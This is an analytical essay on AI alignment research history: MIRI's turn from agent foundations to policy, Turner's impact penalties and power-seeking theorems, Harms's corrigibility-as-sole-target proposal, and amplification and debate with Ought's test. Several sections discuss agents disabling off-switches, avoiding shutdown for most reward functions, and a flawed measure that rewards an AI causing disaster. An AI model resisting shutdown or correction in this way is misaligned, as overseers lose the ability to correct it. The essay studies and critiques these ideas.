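One of his earlier forecasts can at least be compared with events. He had expected secrecy to make the research faster, but in 2020 he gave slowness as part of the reason for losing hope. That doesn't prove secrecy slowed the work, which might have been slower still in public. But Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, later wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and that he thought this slowed it significantly, contrary to some views at MIRI. He also wrote that his time there had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. People always expected something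 to happen if MIRI found something good enough, but he never knew what. This is one person's impression, but he had worked under the policy, unlike most of its critics.

### From pessimism to policy, 2021 to January 2024

MIRI's leaders spent much of the next two years writing about their general views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and a post presenting "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. A commenter who defended MIRI's honesty still found the "death with dignity" post needlessly confusing. Malo Bourgon later summarised the essays as arguing that smarter-than-human AI might come soon, that nobody was close to knowing how to align it, and that most of the field was working on questions that didn't address the main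 difficulties or was assuming those difficulties away. He included MIRI among those who had made little progress.

These essays argue about the problem as a whole and don't describe MIRI's own experiments. It isn't even entirely clear what MIRI was working on at the time. The employee who wrote in 2025 that a research push of 2020 and 2021 had failed remembered it as an ambitious project that committed many people to a speculative idea. Bourgon's account of 2021 and 2022 mentions only a search for better plans, modest support for the two older programmes and "some exploration of other research ideas". Either the employee meant the last phase of the 2017 programme, or MIRI ran another large project that its strategy statements barely mention.

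In January 2024 Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous autumn, set out MIRI's new priorities in order: to try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a wide audience in support of that, and to continue some research. He said MIRI had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public had taken the danger more seriously than it had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and at a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone to estimate the chance of doom.

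The new strategy reversed MIRI's 2018 position. Soares wrote that year that other people were already doing plenty of outreach and that MIRI's comparative advantage was in research. By 2024, Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to succeed.

Bourgon printed a dissent from a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, in a footnote. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought research was still its greater strength over a longer period, as Soares had in 2018. She wanted more staff doing experiments. She proposed work that could support regulation, such as finding measurements to base safety standards on, and thought the agent foundations team's experience could help develop the theory. She thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI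 companies were needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also doubted that regulation would make substantial progress within one to three years, and expected to achieve more by influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers.

Thiergart objects to how MIRI uses its staff, and she didn't say that alignment was going well. Her forecast about regulation includes a date, which makes it easier to check than most of what the leadership wrote.

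### How the agent foundations team left

MIRI's agent foundations team continued for more than three years after the 2017 programme failed, but it stayed the same size and MIRI made no effort to expand it. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and backed the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal and financial structure while raising its own restricted funds, but decided against both. MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar" and described its effort as a true attempt at one of the most crucial problems humanity faces.

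Demski described the same event more bluntly, writing in August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year taking part in the decision. But he did not think the research had failed. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly what he had been doing, and he planned to.

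Demski's main project was tiling agents, the study of when an AI that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe. An AI designing a successor at least as intelligent as itself can't predict in detail what the successor will do, so it needs general grounds for trusting it. Demski hoped the same mathematics would help people work out when they could justifiably trust an AI.

In the replies to the newsletter *MIRI updates* on LessWrong, Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the leadership's reasons more frankly. He said the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations for MIRI to keep supporting the work, though he personally thought it good that the work existed. One reader was surprised that MIRI would not even lend the team its legal structure. The reader argued that the point of halting AI development is to use the extra time for something, so an organisation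 that wants a halt should want this kind of research to continue.

Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor other directions. His answer explains why the team was not a priority, but not why MIRI turned down the cheaper arrangement.

A supporter who advised the team first drafted an open letter against the decision. After talking to the team's members, he concluded that they would be better off raising their own money than working inside an organisation that was not hopeful about their research. That depended on their finding a new home. A later comment in the thread reported that an organisation set up for several of them had won only small grants, and that the work still had no proper home.

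MIRI's verdict on agent foundations is therefore negative, but it differs from the 2020 verdict. The leaders judged that the work would not pay off soon enough. They did not say that the theorems were wrong or the questions misguided. Someone who expects advanced AI in 25 years could accept what MIRI wrote about its team and still have good reason to work on the same problems.

### What MIRI says about the results themselves

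MIRI's strategy statements never go through the agent foundations results one by one and say what each achieved. Scattered remarks come closest:

- In 2018 Soares listed MIRI's successes, including logical induction, several decision theories and early statements of problems such as corrigibility, which is about designing an AI that lets people correct it. He said that logical induction was not a full answer to how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works but "does feel like an interesting hint".
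- In a fundraising post at about the same time, MIRI called its recent public results in the area "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers.
- In 2020, when MIRI asked its researchers for highlights, Demski called one of his own arguments a "large-ish decision theory result".
- In 2021 MIRI ranked Garrabrant's finite factored sets, a new mathematical framework, among its largest results to date.

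All but the first of these compare results with other results. None says how much closer any theorem brought anyone to an aligned AI. One of the forthcoming papers in the 2018 comparison was by Soares, who said he had solved the original version of the tiling problem and would publish the solution "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Neither the 2020 update nor Bourgon's 2024 statement mentions it.

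The most promising starting point for a proper assessment is MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), in which Garrabrant took over Soares's job of forecasting each year's progress in five research areas. Readers can score these forecasts afterwards, but MIRI did not revisit them when it explained the team's departure.

MIRI might answer that deconfusion is hard to measure. Soares admitted in 2018 that outsiders had to judge it mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. But he also supplied a usable test when he described logical induction by stating what he and his colleagues could not do before it and what they could do afterwards. He apologised that his academic papers had explained poorly what had confused him. A list in that form, with a third column for what remained confusing, would not have to reveal any secrets and might fill two pages. Without one, it is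 hard to weigh the remark of an employee who in 2025 called the team "a slam dunk at the time", even though the employee gave the reason that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

### The statements of December 2024 and 2025

In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) put its position more strongly, saying that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. It expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, so lack of money is unlikely to explain the loss of the agent foundations team. When a LessWrong reader asked what MIRI had produced that year, a member of its communications team said the list the reader had found was incomplete, but conceded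 that MIRI's public output had been "quite small".

The update also simplified MIRI's past, saying that for most of its 24 years the institute had concentrated on the technical problem of building such systems safely. Bourgon's longer account, from eleven months earlier, describes several changes of focus. MIRI's founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky realised that this was wrong, and by about 2003 they had turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 they worked mainly on building communities concerned with reasoning well and with risks to humanity's survival. Agent foundations became the focus only in 2013. A reader of the update could believe that more than two decades of concentrated research had failed, but by Bourgon's dates it was closer to one decade.

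In its appeal to donors at the end of 2025, MIRI said its aim was to raise the alarm about the race to superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that any superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. MIRI's policy researchers had drafted an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system. For 2026, MIRI planned to hire more people for communications and policy and to keep a small amount of alignment research in-house. It thought it was too early to judge the book's effect confidently, though members of Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking.

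### Three claims that are easy to run together

By the end of 2024, MIRI was claiming that its own work had failed, that the whole field was too slow, and that governments should halt development. Readers should judge these three claims separately.

The evidence that MIRI's own work failed is testimony from people who had wanted it to succeed. This is good evidence about the 2017 programme and, on the question of timing, about MIRI's confidence in agent foundations, but it hardly bears on anyone else's research. The 2017 programme was an attempt to do without gradient descent, so its failure gives little information about whether people can align systems that gradient descent produces.

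The claim that the field is too slow compares the speed of alignment research with the time left. MIRI's evidence for the time left is a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023. Their median guess was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years, and the mean was 14.6, with one person guessing 52. The poll sampled people who already worked at MIRI, so it shows what they believed and is weak evidence of when such AI will arrive. MIRI's evidence for the speed of research is its own view that most of the field is avoiding the central difficulties, and anyone who disagrees about what those are will reject it. Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody yet knew how to name the alignment problem precisely. That could be a reason for pessimism, but it also makes it harder to be sure how far away a solution is.

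A commenter under Bourgon's statement thought that researchers might still solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. As a comparison, the commenter cited physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Even Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but it was Einstein who took the final step. The commenter worried that MIRI was treating its own concepts as correct and concluding that further effort was hopeless.

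The commenter's comparison with physics is less persuasive than the argument from the number of researchers, because we mostly hear about the confused fields in which an Einstein turned up. But if ten or twenty people made similar assumptions, their failures are not ten or twenty separate pieces of evidence, just as four failures with the same faulty autoencoders are not four. If MIRI's researchers are about right on timing, though, ten years could be too late, so the commenter's case depends on progress coming "perhaps much sooner".

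The claim that governments should halt development needs more support than the other two, because it requires showing that a halt is achievable, that it would be better than the alternatives and that people would use the time well. Bourgon's evidence about the magazine article and the Senate forum shows that influential people are willing to listen, but not that governments would agree to a treaty and enforce it. His fallback was an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project if governments later decide they need to.

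But the case for a halt doesn't depend on being as pessimistic as MIRI. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, thought there was about a 50% chance that humanity would lose most of the future's value because alignment failed. He thought humanity was about as likely to lose most of that value even if alignment succeeded. He considered these odds more than enough to justify something like a pause. A MIRI staff member in the same discussion relied more on the technical claim that nobody would solve alignment in time, and said that without it they would be "much less gung-ho" about government intervention.

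### If alignment turns out to be easier

Dai worried mainly that MIRI's confidence could harm others. If MIRI tells the public that alignment is very hard and there is apparent progress a few years later, he argued, MIRI and its allies would lose so much credibility that they could no longer switch to other messages about the dangers of AI. This would happen whether the progress was real or an illusion that most people couldn't recognize. He recalled telling MIRI as early as 2011 that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and thought it was now probably overconfident in the other direction.

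Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it proved wrong about genuine progress, people should trust it less on other subjects and listen more to whoever had been right. The MIRI staff member had drafted almost the same answer, and added that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares and that MIRI did not rely entirely on alignment being extremely hard. Policymakers can check fairly easily that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but they can hardly verify that a solution is generations away.

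This answers the charge that MIRI should soften its views for the sake of strategy, and Dai agreed that people should report their beliefs honestly. It is a weaker answer to the illusory case, where the public would trust MIRI less even though MIRI had been right. It also doesn't address Dai's fear that mistakes in a large campaign could discredit everyone who calls for a pause, including people who, like him, had never claimed to know how hard alignment is.

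## Judging a theorist's reversal: impact measures, power-seeking theorems and corrigibility

MIRI's leaders gave up on research that outsiders couldn't inspect, but anyone with enough patience can check published theorems line by line. A proof can be correct even if its application is wrong, so a theorist's second thoughts about published work don't necessarily mean that the mathematics was wrong, as people often conclude. A proof fails if somebody finds a case that meets every assumption but breaks the conclusion, while an application fails if the assumptions don't fit the thing people wanted to know about. For example, Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. A navigator who relies on this for a triangle across the Atlantic will go wrong because the Earth's surface is curved, even though the proof is correct.

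Alex Turner has changed his mind about two bodies of work, one on limiting the side effects of AI and one on why AI might seek power. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has changed his mind about parts of his proposal for an AI whose only goal is to accept correction.

### Penalising side effects

Suppose a robot earns a reward for crossing a room quickly. If breaking a vase on the shortest path doesn't reduce the reward, the robot has no reason to go round it. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers hoped to penalise any action with a large effect, whatever it affected. They call this penalty an impact measure, and the hard part is defining "large".

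Earlier impact measures tracked changes in the world itself. Turner objected that a bomb going off in an empty desert changes the landscape, but nobody loses the ability to do anything they wanted to do. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which the designer can pick at random. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on that goal if it took action a in situation s and then did its best, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

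penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a proportion, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. As an invented example, suppose a robot that does nothing could earn 10 on each of three auxiliary goals, while one that knocks over the vase could earn only 10, 9 and 4. The penalty is 0 + 1 + 6 = 7 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the value in most of the experiments, knocking over the vase lowers the robot's reward by about 0.16.

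The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent facing shutdown could raise its scores on every auxiliary goal by hiding somewhere in the factory, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. At every step, the agent also compares acting with doing nothing at that step. If it instead compared the world with how things would have been had it never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from the rubbish might save it, collect the reward and then throw the vase away.

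### Testing the penalty

The researchers tried the method in five tiny grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out;
- bumping into a person who is pacing about;
- disabling an off-switch before it can shut the agent down;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward and then putting it back;
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

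The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and the researchers deducted 2 for the side effect without letting the agent see the deduction. By default they gave it 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough. None of the goals was written with crates or vases in mind. The method worked because goals overlap, so jamming a crate into a corner makes many other things harder to do.

The simplest version of the agent, which learned without a model of its surroundings, failed the off-switch test. It had two steps in which to disable the switch. If it did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately seemed to make little difference. The penalty for doing so was therefore only 1. Compared with actually shutting down, the penalty would have been 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which rewards are discounted at each step. At the usual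 γ of 0.996, that is 250. To remedy this, the researchers had the agent plan nine steps ahead and compare whole sequences of actions. These planning agents had perfect models of their worlds in the experiments, but a robot in a real factory would not.

The value of λ also matters a great deal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, and the adjusted reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

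In 2020 Turner and others tried the method in a larger and more chaotic game. The agent earned rewards for destroying red dots and also learned to leave fragile green patterns alone, although its reward did not include them. This time a single auxiliary goal was enough, and no designer had to write it.

### Why the proponents moved on

In a September 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Turner raised a problem that grid-world experiments could not reveal. Every developer who uses the method has to decide how cautious to make it, and a less cautious setting gets more work out of the system. If many developers decide independently, the least cautious one sets the risk for everybody. Turner expected someone to choose a setting that was not cautious enough. He added that the method does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the objective its designers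 gave it.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind had developed a rival measure based on which situations an agent can still reach. In May of the same year, she told Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. Filan had asked about the weather. A small action today may change the weather a year from now, which probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a city should. The difference is that people care about the second and not the first. This problem hardly arises in a grid world, which has only a few objects, all put there by the designers because they matter.

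In 2022, looking back on his PhD, Turner called attainable utility preservation pointless for aligning advanced AI, though he still thought it was a cool result. Krakovna commented that she had also moved on from impact measures, which she found not very useful except for clearing up confusion. Their agreement is more convincing than either verdict alone because they had backed different measures.

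But Turner gave readers a reason to be careful with his harsher remarks. He had recently become excited about a new theory of how training shapes an AI's motives, and he noticed that he suddenly felt worse about several older approaches, including his own, even though the theory had given him no specific objections to them. He suspected that he had only then felt able to admit how little hope he had for them.

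The reasons he gave in October 2024 are more useful than the change of mood. He had expected advanced AI to grow out of robotics and simulated games, but it learned from human language instead. He found it hard to imagine that a robot run by a language model would know someone wanted a clean room and still smash the vases by taking the request too literally. It might break them by accident, but an impact penalty would not make it less clumsy. He thought his method might one day help AI agents learn to check with people before doing anything drastic, unless asking the agents to check turned out to be enough.

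*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes up part of that hope. It replaces the agent's reward estimates with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This helps a developer who has already decided what rate is tolerable, but it does not address Turner's worry that some developers will tolerate too much.

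The formula and the experiments are still valid, and people are still building on them, but Turner no longer believes in the situation they were designed for, in which an agent single-mindedly maximises a badly written reward. The method may still suit small systems whose mistakes people can correct. Turner gave the example of a warehouse robot that wanders off instead of smashing the furniture, but said he was not optimistic about using impact measures on powerful AI.

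### A theorem about staying switched on

Researchers had long suspected that a capable AI would resist shutdown and gather resources because both help with almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that this projected human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace these intuitions with proofs.

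For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Each of the four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always makes the best choice. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent avoids shutdown for 75% of reward functions, even though none of them rewards staying on as such.

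The researchers defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from situation s under reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the situation it is already in, and the fraction at the front converts the total into reward per step. In the small case, the shutdown outcome has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The situation with three choices has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power and is also the best choice for most reward functions.

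The result doesn't depend on the rewards being spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 possible orders, and the highest reward falls on shutdown in six of them. Turner and colleagues used symmetries of this kind to prove results about much larger environments.

The theorems hold only under certain conditions. If the agent cares only about its next step, and that step leads to a single state where it will choose later, staying switched on is the best choice only half the time. Turner also published an example in which an impatient agent, with rewards that tend to be high, does best to enter a dead end for about 91% of reward functions, even though the other path would have left it a choice. His work on impact measures and the power-seeking theorems both went into his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*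 (2022). He did not reverse his position because he found a mistake in the proofs.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected future work to translate their theory to the policies that real systems learn, and they made no claims about when AI might seek power on a large scale. In a blog post about the theorems, Turner also warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, but he suggested that the results should still worry people. He argued that if you had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings would usually blow up your computer and kill you, you wouldn't start typing your thesis just because it isn't random.

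The analogy assumes that the behaviour of perfect agents is a good guide to the behaviour of trained ones, which Richard Ngo disputed in a long exchange with him. Ngo argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. It would list the right move for every situation, which is different from real skill. A human who was optimal for reproductive fitness would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, so thinking about such a creature would not help explain how people behave.

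Turner answered that physicists start with simplified models and add the complications later. Ngo replied that Turner's simplifications distorted the problem so much that the model no longer described it. He also doubted that the goals a network might learn would resemble the full range of possible reward functions. Turner still strongly doubted that the idealised theory made people's reasoning worse.

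He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been very right, that ignoring him had been "a serious error", and that this error had made his own work much less influential than it could have been. He still thought the theorems were interesting, but as results about agents that make plans to satisfy goals of their own, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

The distinction matters because of a second mistake that Turner came to see in the paper, which treated reward as the agent's goal. During training, rewards adjust the network so that some behaviour becomes more likely, and the resulting network need not have reward as a goal at all. Turner describes this as reward chiselling circuits into an AI. If he is right, even a proof about every possible reward function doesn't settle what goals a trained system will have.

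He added disclaimers to the paper and to his blog post. In October 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop leading people to think that optimal policies are relevant to forecasting what training produces.

Krakovna valued the power-seeking work more than Turner did. When he wrote in 2022 that he should have dropped it much earlier, she asked why. He asked her to imagine a future historian writing that alignment might not have been solved without his theorems, and he thought this sounded implausible. She thought it could happen, since people might use his definitions to build systems that don't seek power. She had also often sent the paper to DeepMind colleagues, especially those working on reinforcement learning, because a formal conference paper was a much better reference for them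 than the older essays.

Turner's historian test is too strict, because hardly any research project would pass it. But Krakovna's second argument is an example of what came to worry him. The theorems don't support the conclusion that trained systems will seek power, even if that conclusion turns out to be true. The mathematics is still sound, but a capable AI can't be equated with a perfect maximiser of its reward.

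### The 2022 paper on retargetability

Turner prefers a 2022 sequel, which drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It relies on retargetability, meaning that changing a setting, such as a goal, readily changes which outcome the system brings about.

The small case gives the same result for agents that are not optimal. Suppose an easily satisfied agent picks at random from the outcomes that score at least 0.5, or from all of them if none does. Across the 24 ways of assigning the rewards, it picks each outcome equally often, so it stays on three times out of four. An agent that looks for the worst outcome also stays on three times out of four. Both usually stay on because more outcomes are available to an agent that does.

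Turner thinks this paper is better for showing machine learning researchers the danger and at least has a chance of applying to real systems. He also wrote that it still makes the mistake about reward, though less badly. Whenever he imagined posting about it, he felt that sharing the result would only make people's confusion worse.

The new assumption also needs checking. The three-in-four figure comes from weighting every assignment of rewards equally, but developers don't choose what to train for at random. That most conceivable goals favour staying on is weak evidence about a system trained specifically to accept shutdown, and better evidence about one whose goals nobody intended or understands. Ngo's doubt about which goals networks learn therefore applies to the sequel as well.

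The philosopher David Thorstad, who had no part in this research, argued in 2024 that power-seeking theorems do not support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. His agreement with Turner matters because he had neither Turner's pride in the theorems nor a new theory to replace them.

His conclusion also points to a gap that Turner's reversal does not address. Even for a perfect agent, getting from avoiding an off-switch to disempowering people takes a separate argument. In the small case, more power means having three possible outcomes instead of one, and an agent could keep all three open without taking anything from anyone. Turner had acknowledged this limit in his first blog post, where he noted that his results did not prove power-seeking to be bad for others.

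### Corrigibility as the only goal

*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposed making corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown, an AI's only goal. Harms called this idea corrigibility as a singular target. Almost any other goal gives an AI a reason to resist change, because a changed AI might stop pursuing it. If corrigibility comes first and everything else comes from people's instructions, that conflict should not arise.

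Harms thought corrigibility was simple enough for AI systems to imitate with existing training methods, at least in familiar settings. He also hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, but he was not sure, since opposing pressures might make such systems less corrigible over time. He offered a formal measure of corrigibility and warned that it almost certainly didn't capture what he meant.

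*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) presented the proposal to machine learning researchers as a way to build models whose overriding aim is to help designated people guide, correct and control them. In October that year, Harms told Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed, meaning no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. In November, in *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, he debated Gillen, who doubted that the plan would lead to a better-behaved superintelligence on an early attempt. Five days after the debate appeared online, Harms published a critique of his own work and credited Gillen with convincing him of two of its three points.

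### The measure that rewarded ruin

Harms found the flaw in his formal measure himself, while working through a toy problem at a forum user's request. The measure was supposed to be high when an AI empowers the person it serves. In the simplified form he used to explain the flaw, it is

power = average of [v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random from those a person might hold. The function f gives the outcome the AI brings about, given the person's real values (its first entry) and the values the person's actions express (its second). The term before the minus sign is how good the outcome is, judged by v, when the person acts on v. The term after it is how good the outcome is, still judged by v, when the person acts on v′ instead. The difference was meant to show how much the person's choices matter.

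Harms had reasoned that an AI maximising this measure would simply do what the person asked for through their actions. But suppose outcomes score from 0 to 10. The obedient AI gets 10 for the term before the minus sign. An outcome chosen to suit one set of values might score 4 by another, so the AI's total is 10 − 4 = 6.

Another possible AI obeys only when the person's actions don't match their real values, and causes a disaster when they do. The first term is still 10, since the actions express v and the real values are v′. In the second term the two match, so the AI causes a disaster, which scores 0 under almost any values. Its total is 10 − 0 = 10, which is higher than the total for obedience. The numbers are invented, but any numbers in which a disaster scores below 4 give the same ranking. Real people's actions usually match their values, so in real use this AI would cause a disaster.

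This failure differs from Turner's because every assumption holds, yet the conclusion that maximising the measure produces obedience is still false. Harms considered removing the subtracted term, but an AI might then gather power for itself while waiting for ambiguous instructions to become clear. Another repair kept the term but made the formula more complicated. He decided to abandon the measure except as a cautionary tale.

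Publishing a formula lets other people check it but doesn't mean that anyone has. Harms's mistake stood for about 17 months. As far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had seriously checked the formula, and no one who had read his work seemed to have noticed the problem.

### The bowl and the engine

The second flaw concerns the image of a ball rolling down into a bowl. Harms pointed out that an AI might behave almost perfectly, and so seem close to full corrigibility, while its design prevents it from getting any closer. Its developers would then have to build a new kind of system, which might be much less corrigible. Small adjustments might be enough, but Harms called this a significant extra assumption and said he was not at all confident it was true.

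The third flaw is that developers may quickly run out of signs that anything is wrong. A mechanic can replace parts until an engine stops grinding, then drive the car to check that the fault is gone. Developers can also train an AI until the warning signs disappear, but they can't safely check whether the problem remains by releasing a system that might cause a catastrophe. A good theory of how minds work would show them what else to check. Harms thinks that without one, they will probably end up with a system that only looks safer.

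Harms still believes that corrigibility is a better target than a full set of human values. He argues that it is simpler to specify and that people might recover from narrowly missing it, whereas narrowly missing human values could be catastrophic. This argument is only just compatible with the flaw in the bowl image. After a near miss, people may still be able to switch the AI off and try again, even if the AI does nothing to correct itself. But if the warning signs have disappeared, they may not know that they have missed. His argument is therefore a better reason to prefer corrigibility to human values as a target than to expect it to succeed.

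### What reviewers made of it

One of the two later reviews beneath the overview is by someone who thinks most people still underestimate the proposal. This reviewer had paid little attention to the formal measure and saw no need for one under current training methods. The reviewer accepted that the bowl is an imperfect image, but thought a weaker version of the advantage was still important. The reviewer also thought the lack of warning signs counted against how developers train and verify AI in general, not against corrigibility as a target.

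That last point is right, since a developer aiming at human values would face the same problem. But Harms had presented slow, careful refinement as how his target could lead to safe superintelligence, so losing the warning signs also weakens his plan. The reviewer was also more optimistic than Harms that some current training methods would generalise well enough for people to hand the remaining problems to more capable AI systems, but nothing in the proposal supports that hope.

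The other reviewer, who claimed no expertise in machine learning or agent foundations, took the bowl problem more seriously and thought the formula might be fixable. The reviewer suggested comparing the person's result with what they would get by acting on other values or by doing nothing, whichever is better. A simpler repair, in a footnote, would stop the AI from ruining the world but not from accumulating resources and handing them to its user. The reviewer wanted someone to test the possible repairs, and how hard it is to train an AI out of a slightly wrong idea of its user's power, but did not know who would do it.

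## Assembling a verdict from scattered statements: amplification, factored cognition and debate

Turner and Harms each wrote down what they had changed their minds about. No proponent seems to have done the same for amplification, the use of AI assistants to supervise stronger AI, although *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) listed it among the "major contenders". By the end of 2021 Paul Christiano, who proposed it, had moved on to other work, and so had Ought, the nonprofit that tested its central assumption. Readers have to piece together their reasons from scattered remarks.

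It helps to record the original date of each remark, whether it concerns the whole approach or only one experiment, and whether it includes a reason for stopping. The original date matters because blog posts and talks often reappear on other sites years later. Reasons will be the hardest to find, because people tend to announce what they are doing next without explaining why they left their previous work.

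### Answering a question by splitting it up

Christiano wanted a way to train AI on questions whose answers people can't judge, such as which of two infrastructure bills would do more good. His method, iterated distillation and amplification, works like this:

1. Train a model, A₀, to imitate a person answering simple questions.
2. Give a person a harder question and many copies of A₀. The person splits the question into smaller ones, hands them to the copies and combines their answers. This is the amplification step.
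3. Train a new model, A₁, to produce directly the answer that the person and the copies reached together. This is the distillation step.
4. Repeat with copies of A₁, and so on.

In symbols, Aₙ₊₁ = distil(person + copies of Aₙ). If the person always splits a question into five, A₁ does the work of a person with five helpers. A₂ does the work of a person whose five helpers have five helpers each, and A₁₀ corresponds to a tree with 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, small questions at the bottom. Nobody has to answer all of those questions individually, because each model has learned to do the work of the layers below it. The hope is that the person and the copies together are always more capable than the model they are training, and can therefore keep it aligned.

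All this depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can break any complex task into simpler and simpler pieces until someone can do each piece without seeing the rest. Christiano explained why to Filan on AXRP in December 2021 by imagining the training in reverse. The last model's hardest task was built from pieces that the previous model could do, and so on back to tasks a person could do alone.

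Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, depends on much the same hypothesis. Two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge. Each tries to lead the judge to the weakest point in the other's argument, so the judge needs to examine only a small part of the tree.

In 2019, Paul Christiano was relatively optimistic about amplification, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He thought that if it was not the answer, it would probably share subproblems with whatever approach was.

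### Ought's test with film reviews

Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on people, without any machine learning. An expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

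The judges never saw the review. Each was shown a single step, for example one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false. Ought collected 2,722 judgments and tried three versions of each argument:

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
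| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it was. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and when they had to choose between true and false they got 20 of 51 right. The table lists their accuracy as 55% because Ought chose the cut-offs for each column after seeing the results. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. With other cut-offs, accuracy in the last column fell to 59% or 55%, and Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed so much about the same step.

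The last two columns are the important comparison for amplification, since the hypothesis is that splitting an argument further helps. With the longer arguments, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one. Ought wrote that its results did not show whether the two versions differed significantly, and that this was among the most interesting questions to follow up.

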